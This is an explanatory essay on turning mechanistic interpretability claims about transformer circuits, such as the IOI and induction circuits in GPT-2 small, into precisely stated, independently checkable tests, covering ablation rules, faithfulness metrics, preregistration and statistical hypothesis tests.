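# Turning mechanistic interpretability claims into independently checkable artifacts

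## What is being claimed, and what makes a check independent

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the method that the finished weights carry out, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split that work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. The result is a claim about which parts of a particular model produce a particular behaviour, and how. The people who propose a claim normally test it too. Whether an outsider can repeat the tests without taking their word for anything depends on the form in which the claim is presented.

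### The network as a graph

One can draw a network's computation as a graph with no loops, in which nodes compute values and edges pass them to later nodes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) treats this graph as a causal graph, in which changing the value at one node can change any later node that depends on it, including the output. Networks are easier to experiment on than most causal systems because a researcher can read any node, overwrite it, and rerun the rest of the computation.

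The most relevant networks here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, scores every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of a transformer's parts.

The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, which is a running total at each position of the text. Every later part takes its input from the total and adds its output back in:

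$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

(The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each part.) Because each part only adds to the stream, its output can reach any later part directly, even across many layers.

Attention heads move information between positions. The query-key part of a head sets where the information comes from. For position $i$ it gives each position $j$ up to $i$ the score $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The output-value part sets what moves:

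$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

A head "attends" to a token when $A_{ij}$ is large there. With the weights $A$ held fixed, the head is a linear map, which makes it much easier to analyse than the other main part, the MLP layer. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}} z)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit separately. At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the last residual vector into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary.

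*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) mainly uses a model shaped like GPT-2 small, a modest language model by current standards. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and 3,072 MLP units, and each residual vector contains 768 numbers.

### Circuits, and the induction head as an example

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computational graph that is claimed to produce a behaviour. Its size depends heavily on what counts as a node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count between 234 and 1,188 nodes in their five main models when the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they are single MLP neurons.

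The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer transformers that had no MLP layers at all. Suppose a text contains the tokens "cat blue seven" and, some way further on, "cat" again. The model predicts "blue". Two heads produce this, one after the other:

1. At "blue", a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about the token before it, "cat", into the residual stream.
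2. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer (the induction head) compares its query with the keys at earlier positions. The key at "blue" now carries a trace of "cat", so the two match and the head attends to "blue".
3. The output-value part of the same head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is "blue".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by the two properties at work here, prefix matching and copying.

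Elhage and colleagues ran their model on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times, where statistics about which word usually follows which are no help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, but weaker evidence about how they do it, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, a model with position information in its residual stream can implement induction by a second algorithm. So they also looked at the weights. In every induction head, the matrices that should do the matching and the copying had strongly positive eigenvalues, which is roughly what you would expect from matrices that map a token to itself. They caution that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

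The term "induction head" has since been applied to other mechanisms. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports induction heads in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Some of those heads match on the token that comes *after* the blank. Nobody can therefore check the claim "this model has an induction head" until someone specifies which heads, which algorithm and which texts it refers to.

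### Ablation

To find out whether a part matters, researchers overwrite its output and watch what changes. This is ablation. Let $z$ be the output of the part and $m$ some measure of behaviour, such as the logit of the correct token. Mueller and colleagues write the effect on an input $x$ as

$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $z_1$ is the value that arises by itself, $z_2$ is the replacement, and "do" marks an intervention from outside. The formula is silent on where $z_2$ comes from, and there are three common answers.

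Zero ablation inserts zeros, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that it typically lies outside the range of values the network was trained on. Mean ablation inserts the part's average output over a dataset. Resampling ablation inserts the value the same part takes on another input from the dataset, and averages the effect over many draws. In the example, resampling the previous-token head leaves a well-formed trace of the wrong token, such as "lamp", at the position of "blue". If the account of the circuit is right, the match then fails and the network no longer predicts "blue".

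Mean ablation and resampling ablation can give different results. If a component outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, mean ablation replaces its output with 0, which never occurs in a normal run. Resampling ablation replaces it with +1 or −1 and averages the damage. Both methods remove only information that varies across the dataset, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every text in the dataset is in English, a component that detects the language will appear to do nothing. A claim must therefore include its domain, the set of inputs to which it applies.

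How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the question. Oskin ablated the components that his method picks out for a prediction. Then he did the reverse, keeping those components and replacing everything else.

| Replacement | Prediction changes when the circuit is ablated | Prediction survives when only the circuit is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

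The choice of replacement hardly matters when the circuit is removed. Li and Subramani likewise found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation for circuits made of heads and MLP layers. But the choice changes the result tenfold when only the circuit is kept. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model adds to the residual stream pushes against the predicted token, so zeroing the rest of the model removes that opposition and makes the circuit look better. A researcher who could pick the replacement after seeing the results could truthfully report either 33% or 3% for the same circuit.

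### Builder, checker and certificate

At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out $2^{67}-1$ by hand on a blackboard. On the other side of the board he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Both calculations gave 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and Cole sat down without having spoken. Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876 that the number must have factors but could not find them. Cole said that finding them took him "three years of Sundays", but the audience could check them in less than an hour without trusting him or knowing his method.

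Cole was the builder, the person (or AI system) that produces a claim and the evidence for it. The audience was the checker. The two factors were the certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm a stated claim by a fixed procedure. Computer scientists have made this a principle of program design. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that take an input $x$ and return both an answer $y$ and a certificate $w$ that $y$ is correct for $x$.

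A checking procedure should be sound, meaning that false claims never pass, and complete, meaning that every true claim has some certificate that passes. Mehlhorn's lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* define soundness as the requirement that if an answer $y$ is wrong, the checker accepts no certificate $w$, even one from a builder who is trying to cheat. Multiplying the proposed factors is a sound and complete check for the claim "this number is composite", but the claim "this number is prime" needs a different sort of certificate. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Neither property implies that certificates are easy to find or check, so it is a separate question whether explanations of networks, like Cole's factors, are hard to find but easy to check.

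A checker always has to accept some things unchecked, and these are called the trusted base. For Cole's audience, the trusted base was the rules of multiplication and their own arithmetic. It need not include the builder's program. In another version of the same talk, Mehlhorn observes that one could keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

The trusted base for a claim about a network is much larger, and tends to include the software that runs the model, the dataset, the ablation code and the definition of the measure. Re-running the same analysis won't reveal mistakes in any of these. Elhage and colleagues attached a correction to their diagram of which heads feed into which, because a library they had written to speed up matrix algebra contained a bug. A reader who re-ran the analysis with the same library would have got the same wrong diagram, but one who used a different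 library might have noticed the error. In practice, "independent" mostly means that the check does not share the parts that could be wrong.

### Measurements, tests and proofs

Evidence for a claim about a network can be a measurement, a statistical test or a proof, and they license quite different conclusions.

A measurement is a number that somebody else can reproduce: with these weights and these 500 sequences, ablating this head lowers accuracy by so much. Re-running it catches invented numbers and sloppy reporting. It does not show that the number means what the builder thinks it means. Oskin gives an instructive case. He compared two ways of choosing a set of components, to see which set better preserved the model's predictions when everything else was replaced. One way traced each component's inputs back through the network, and the other simply took the largest direct contributors.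 On 28 predictions, tracing won by 54% to 32%. On 150 it lost, 60% to 65%. Anyone who re-ran the original 28 would have confirmed the 54 and the 32 exactly, and would have come away with the wrong idea. At 28 predictions a percentage near one half carries a margin of about 19 points either way. (At 150 the margin is still about 8, so the five-point loss is not secure either. On GPT-2 itself the loss was 65% to 87%, which is much harder to put down to chance.)

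A statistical test fixes beforehand what result would count against the claim and how often a false claim may pass by chance, so soundness holds only with some probability. The test also rejects only the alternative its designer chose. Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating a task's circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. The circuit mattered more on most tasks. But for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, ablating the circuits of other tasks did nearly as much harm. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The claim that these circuits matter more than random parts passed its test, but it looks doubtful that each circuit is how the model does its task in particular.

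A proof covers every input in a stated domain, which sampling cannot do. If the domain is small enough, the checker can prove a claim by running the model on every input. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $6 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of just four tokens, so proofs over larger domains have to reason from the weights. A compact proof does this by using an explanation of the model to bound its performance without running every input. The guarantee is absolute, but it applies only to the formal statement. "Accuracy on this domain is at least 90%" can be a theorem even if the explanation of the heads that inspired the proof is partly wrong. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation itself, using resampling to check what each part is said to represent, but it relies on samples and so cannot give the same guarantee.

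### Explanations written by AI systems

This matters more as explanations become too numerous for experts to go through each one. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents (AI systems that plan and run their own experiments) because most interpretability experiments need only a model and some computing power.

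Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They gave it the components of circuits from six published analyses and asked it to work out what each component does. Across the study, the agent made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools, about 14 for each analysis of a component. A person could read the record for one attention head, but nobody is going to read the records for every head in a large model.

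The agent looked competitive when the researchers had another model, OpenAI's GPT-5, match its explanations to those in the published papers. They then prompted Claude, without any experiments, to describe one of the six circuits, a much-studied one in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude reproduced the published circuit, down to the layer and number of individual heads, and GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized it. Because both models had, in effect, been trained on the answer, their agreement on that circuit counts for little. There was also evidence that the agent used its experimental results: when the researchers blended them with scrambled ones, its accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%.

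The earlier human analysis used as the answer key had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may be wrong, or it may have been meant only for the sentences in the original study, where the head may behave more regularly. We can't tell which from the label alone, because it specifies neither the texts it applies to nor the failure rate at which it would count as false.

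## Writing the claim so that it can fail

The problem with labels like "previous-token head" is not new. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuitions built from individual examples, and called for hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. Such hypotheses are harder to write than they seem, because a claim about a network has many details to specify, and specifying just one differently can reverse the result of the test.

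### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, published the GPT-2 small circuit that Claude later recited without running an experiment. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the tempting wrong answer is "John", the subject. They named the task indirect object identification, or IOI, and traced it to 26 attention heads. The main ones work in three steps:

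1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads at the last position attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

In 2022 this was probably the most detailed account of any language model behavior. Researchers still use the circuit and the tests Wang and colleagues devised for it as reference points.

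### One claim, two verdicts

Stated loosely, the third step is "these heads copy the name". This could mean that the heads copy any name they attend to, and on that reading the claim is true. Wang and colleagues tested it by passing the model's internal representation of a name through a head's output-value matrix and on to the logits, then counting how often the same name was among the top five tokens. The rate was above 95% for each of the three name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

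The claim could also mean that the model answers "Mary" because of these heads and would fail without them. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, and the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%. The claim is false on this reading, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, compensated for the loss.

Both experiments are sound, and someone defending the loose sentence could cite whichever one suited them.

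### Filling in the blanks

Here is what it takes to turn the second reading into a statement that can fail.

1. The exact model and parts. The claim concerns GPT-2 small as released, which a hash of the weights file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) can identify, and heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, giving the layer first and counting from zero. An altered copy is a different model. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved properties of a circuit in a GPT-2-sized model after removing its normalisation layers and replacing some attention heads with short programs, and is careful to claim nothing about the unmodified model.
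2. The domain. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. When they inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. A result on the templates may not survive even a small change in the text.
3. The part of the output that counts. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and GPT-2 small ranked the right one higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) required the right name to be the model's next token, and measured 79.7% on its own prompts.
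4. The measure. Here it is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, averaged over the domain. For the intact model this is 3.56.
5. The ablation rule. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, but took the means over sentences with three unrelated names. Had they averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the fact that one name occurs twice would have survived the ablation. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, note that swapping the two names and changing the template can make different heads look necessary.
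6. The threshold. Any number is a little arbitrary, but a false claim should be likely to miss it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) suggests a useful question: if the mechanism were absent, how likely would the method be to reveal that?
7. The result that would refute the claim, including how many fresh examples the checker should use.

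Put together, with a threshold of one half and a sample of 1,000 chosen for illustration:

> In GPT-2 small, on sentences from the 15 IOI templates, mean-ablating heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last position lowers the average logit difference between the indirect object and the subject by at least half. Mean-ablating a head here means replacing its output with its average output over three-name sentences from the same template. A smaller drop on 1,000 newly generated sentences refutes the claim.

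The 5% drop refutes it comfortably. The failure also points to a better claim, that these heads contribute most *directly* to the answer when the model is intact. Wang and colleagues tested that separately, by replacing only what each head sends straight to the output while leaving the other heads as they were. (Whether a drop in logit difference captures what people mean by "copying" is a further problem, which no amount of precision in the statement removes.)

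### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A claim about a whole circuit needs several tests. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and let $M$ be the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

"Interpretability in the Wild" defines a circuit $C$ as faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ measures performance on the task. The paper reports a gap of 0.46 and a full-model score of 3.56, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's performance.

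But suppose a model contains two separate circuits, either of which can do the whole job. A builder who finds one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score and misses half the mechanism. So Wang and colleagues also required completeness: for *every* subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus$ means "with these parts ablated". In the example, let $K$ be the whole of the circuit that the builder found. Nothing is left of $C$, but the model still works through the other circuit, and the gap is large.

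A circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing one class of heads at a time. Wang and colleagues then built subsets one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire logit difference. They reported that the circuit was incomplete by their own criterion.

Minimality means that the circuit has no idle parts. For every part $v$ there must be some subset $K$ of the others for which

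$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first matters because a backup can hide the effect of removing $v$ alone. Every head in the circuit passed, but with a bar as low as 1% of the original logit difference, and with the builder free to choose a favourable $K$ for each head. Solvers can check stricter grades of minimality.

Judging a circuit by faithfulness alone can lead to choosing the worse explanation. Wang and colleagues tested a cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, and its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Random subsets were enough to show that the cruder circuit was incomplete, although the adversarial search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

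The criteria have kept their names, but their formulas have changed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) counts a circuit as complete if ablating it leaves the model performing about as badly as ablating everything. This applies Wang and colleagues' test to one subset of the circuit, $K = C$, and omits the other 67 million subsets. It takes much less compute, but it makes "complete" a much weaker claim.

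### How far the score moves

The 87% also depends on how the blanks are filled. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices in any ablation test of a circuit: how finely to divide the model; whether to replace a node's output everywhere or only along certain edges or paths; what value to insert; at which token positions; whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. No two of seven earlier studies made the same six choices.

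When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders varied these choices for the IOI circuit, the circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Replacing edges instead of whole nodes raised the score. Ablating at every token position, instead of leaving the circuit's specified positions alone, lowered it. The test closest to the original claim, with edges at specified positions, gave a median well above 100%. This counts against the circuit because it means the rest of the model, which the circuit leaves out, works against the right answer on balance.

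The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85%, but the percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. On some real prompts, the percentage reached tens of thousands. Results also vary widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may fail to match it on many individual prompts.

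Different ablation methods can give different answers about the same edge and all be correct, so the ablation rule is part of the claim. For example, researchers compiled a tiny transformer from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the model carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling ablation replaces them with identical positions, so the edge doesn't belong. Both answers are correct because working out the positions is part of the task under zero ablation, while resampling ablation takes them as given.

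Newer models show the same sensitivity to the choice of replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation, evaluated with values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of such circuits was 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. By contrast, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a result that held under three different ablation rules. Removing the heads with which a model learns to add one to every sum made it return to ordinary addition in 100% of cases. That experiment removed a few heads and left the rest of the model running, and Oskin also found that the choice of replacement mattered little in that setting.

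### Fixing the choices for everyone

One response is to test under several rules and report all the results, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does for fixed sets of heads. Another is to standardise the rules, as *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does in its benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits. *MIB* pairs each prompt with a fixed partner prompt that supplies the values for ablation, and it computes the final score on a private test set. For IOI, that set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

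MIB defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. The baseline matters more than one might think. In a task with three possible answers, a fully ablated model gets about a third right under mean ablation, but 0% if the inserted values always come from a prompt with a different answer.

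Mueller and colleagues also noticed that people had been using "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted circuits that perform well and didn't mind if they outperformed the model, while others wanted circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. So MIB has two scores, both computed over circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, which stops a builder from picking one flattering size. The first is the area under $f$. The second is the area between $f$ and 1, so lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 on the second score and the best method scored 0.02.

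This makes methods comparable, but their scores still depend on the rule chosen. One method scored 0.03 when it searched for circuits using the partner prompts and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the benchmark ablates with partner prompts. They also point out that the partner prompt helps define the task. If the partner prompt replaces one name with a random name, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random one, which is slightly different from the original task.

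### Checking the steps as well as the answer

The tests so far compare outputs. If a builder claims that a model first does one thing and then another, the checker needs a way to test the steps. Causal scrubbing uses a formal hypothesis for this. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the explanation as a second program that runs alongside the model.

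Split the model $t$ into parts $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the explanation into matching steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Write $t_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ parts run in order, and $t_{>i}$ for the rest. The builder must also supply two translators for each stage: $\alpha_i$ turns the model's numbers into the explanation's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into numbers. An explanation is valid with error $\varepsilon$ if each of these equations holds, at every stage $i$, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over inputs $x$ from the domain:

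$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) &= h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x)) && \text{(all steps so far match)}\\
\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) &= h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x))) && \text{(this step matches)}\\
t(x) &= t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x)))) && \text{(all steps so far can replace the model's)}\\
t(x) &= t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x))))) && \text{(this step can replace the model's)}
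\end{aligned}$$

The other equations are still needed alongside those for single steps, because small errors in each step can add up. A checker can estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting violations on test inputs and computing a confidence bound.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of conditions like "$x_0$ or not $x_1$". They concluded that the first layer reads the conditions and that 34 neurons in the second layer respond to formulas satisfied by particular assignments. The model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. They described the neurons in two ways, with small decision trees and with plain lists of assignments. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the error.

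| Account of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the model's answer when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The lists are worse at describing the inside of the model and better at reproducing its answers. A checker who looked only at outputs would have preferred them. (Both substitutions also needed help: unless Palumbo and colleagues set the active neurons to a higher value than the one that counted as "active", the errors rose to 24.9% and 13.5%.)

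The equations also don't define what counts as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested the published explanation of an earlier model that does modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated two internal states at the second step as equal if they had the same downstream effects. When they instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the error was 100%. The looser definition is defensible, since differences without effects may not matter, but it makes the test of the internal steps close to a test of the output. The axioms also leave open how large $\varepsilon$ may be, so the builder has to commit to a number.

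### Registering the claim first

All these blanks let a builder make choices after seeing the results, and a builder can do this without being dishonest. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019) describes what statisticians call a garden of forking paths, in which an analyst makes a series of reasonable decisions, each influenced by the data, and never notices how many other analyses would have come out differently.

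*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much explanations of IOI in GPT-2 small vary with the choice of analysis. The study crossed published options for seven choices, including the search method, the ablation rule and the measure, to get 15,840 analyses. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. The statements from two analyses picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

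Much of that disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale held size fixed and looked only at location, the figure fell to 27%. That number is fairer, but it is still high enough for a builder who prefers one answer to find an analysis that supports it.

Preregistration means publishing the claim, the analysis and the threshold, with a date, before running the test. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), this prevents a claim that misses its threshold from being quietly replaced by a weaker one. Mahale registered the thresholds and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. The paper lists as rejected the registered prediction that the circuits' stability would be indistinguishable from that of random circuits. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) keeps a ledger of every registered prediction, including those that failed or could not be scored.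 Two of its seven registered refutation conditions were met. Researchers can still add analyses after registration. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) labels its additional analyses as post hoc so that readers can discount them.

Sceptics are right that registration isn't the only remedy. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that researchers can identify forking paths, and correct for them, without registering anything. With networks, researchers can also run the alternative analyses, as Mahale did, because repeating an analysis takes only computing time. But this works only if the builder lists the alternatives honestly.

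The date on a registration proves less in interpretability than in psychology or medicine. A drug trial has no data until patients have taken the drug, but anybody can download GPT-2 small and run a test privately before registering a prediction of its result. The project behind *Natural Ungrokking* could partly avoid this problem because it trained its own models. It set aside three training runs for its replication predictions before those runs began, and states that nobody has evaluated, inspected or plotted them since.

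## Testing a circuit by ablation and statistics

Registering a claim in advance fixes the score it has to reach, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough. The IOI circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below GPT-2 small's. Whether that gap is small depends on how other sets of components would have scored, and Wang and colleagues gave no reference distribution. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and proposed five statistical tests to replace the bare scores.

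### Tests for an ideal circuit

Shi and colleagues treat a circuit $C$ as a set of edges. To run $C$ alone, they give every other edge the value it takes on a corrupted prompt. For example, GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, and the corrupted prompt removes that constraint by replacing 1973 with 1901. They run the rest of the model, $\bar C$, alone in the same way.

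Each test has a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data contradict it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null when the p-value is below 0.05. Three of the tests check for properties of an ideal circuit. Below, $s$ is the task score, such as the logit difference, and $M$ is the full model.

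Equivalence means that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other. The null hypothesis is

$$\left|\,P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac12\,\right| < \varepsilon$$

over prompts from the domain, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The test statistic is the distance between one half and the share of prompts on which the circuit wins.

Independence means that nothing relevant to the task remains once the circuit is removed. The null hypothesis is that $s(\bar C)$ and $s(M)$ are statistically independent across prompts. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which detects both linear and nonlinear relationships. To get a p-value, Shi and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the model's scores among the prompts, which destroys any relationship, and count how often the shuffled scores give a higher statistic than the real ones.

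Minimality means that the circuit has no idle edges. Let $\delta(e)$ be the average change in score, up or down, when edge $e$ is removed. To find out how large a change an idle edge would cause, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that it does nothing useful, and remove one of the new edges, $e'$. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives the reference distribution. The null for each edge of the circuit is

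$$P\big(\delta(e) > \delta(e')\big) > 0.9$$

and the statistic is the share of added edges that $e$ beats. Rejecting the null marks $e$ as idle. A circuit with $m$ edges goes through $m$ such tests, so each needs a p-value below $0.05/m$ to count.

The IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts. Suppose this was 24 prompts out of 100. The equivalence test's null hypothesis allows a true win rate as low as about 0.4, and at that rate the probability of a result this lopsided is 0.0006, so the circuit fails. But with two wins in ten prompts, the p-value would have been 0.18 and the circuit would have passed.

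### What six circuits scored

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two belong to tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so their correct circuits can be read from the programs. The induction circuit and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in Python documentation, come from small transformers without MLP layers. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small.

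| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | none (always tied) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring circuit's one passing result is doubtful. Shi and colleagues write in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random additions, and that only the induction and compiled circuits are minimal.

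A bigger problem is that a circuit passes all three tests when the data fail to reject the null, so a checker who collects too little data will pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests. The tests limit how often a good circuit fails, but they are not sound in the sense used earlier. A checker could fix the equivalence test by making the null hypothesis that the circuit and the model differ by more than $\varepsilon$, and passing the circuit only if the data reject it. Even then, the test would count how often the circuit outscores the model and ignore by how much. It would fail a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt, and pass one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

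A failure on minimality is more useful, because it points to particular edges. Shi and colleagues removed edges in order, starting with the least important, and could cut about 50% of them from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' looser minimality test had missed these unneeded edges because it applied only to whole heads.

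### Comparing a circuit with random ones

The other two tests are less strict, and they put the burden of proof on the circuit. Let $G(C)$ be the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so that lower is better, and let $R$ be a random circuit, which Shi and colleagues build by following random paths from input to output until they have enough edges. For sufficiency, the null is that the circuit beats less than 90% of random circuits:

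$$P\big(G(C) < G(R)\big) < 0.9$$

The statistic is the number of wins against 100 random circuits. If the true win rate were exactly 90%, the circuit would win at least 95 times with probability 0.058 and at least 96 times with probability 0.024, so it needs 96 wins to pass at the 5% level. Because passing requires rejecting the null hypothesis, a circuit that beats less than 90% of random circuits will pass at most 5% of the time, however little testing the checker does.

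How much a pass shows depends on the random circuits used for comparison. Beating random circuits of the same size is so easy that this test can't separate good circuits from mediocre ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits ranked above all 100 of the random circuits it was compared with. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies circuits for telling animate things from inanimate ones, random circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower in faithfulness than the discovered ones.

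Shi and colleagues made the test harder by giving the random circuits more edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The induction and docstring circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Random circuits tended to become as faithful as the candidate circuit at about the size where they began to contain all of it, as one would expect if the candidate contained the parts that matter. I think this is the paper's best evidence that the published circuits are far from arbitrary, even though most of them fail the ideal tests.

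Partial necessity is the same idea applied to removal. The null is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time:

$$P\big(G(\bar C) > G(\bar R)\big) \le 0.9$$

The statistic is again a count of wins. All four discovered circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

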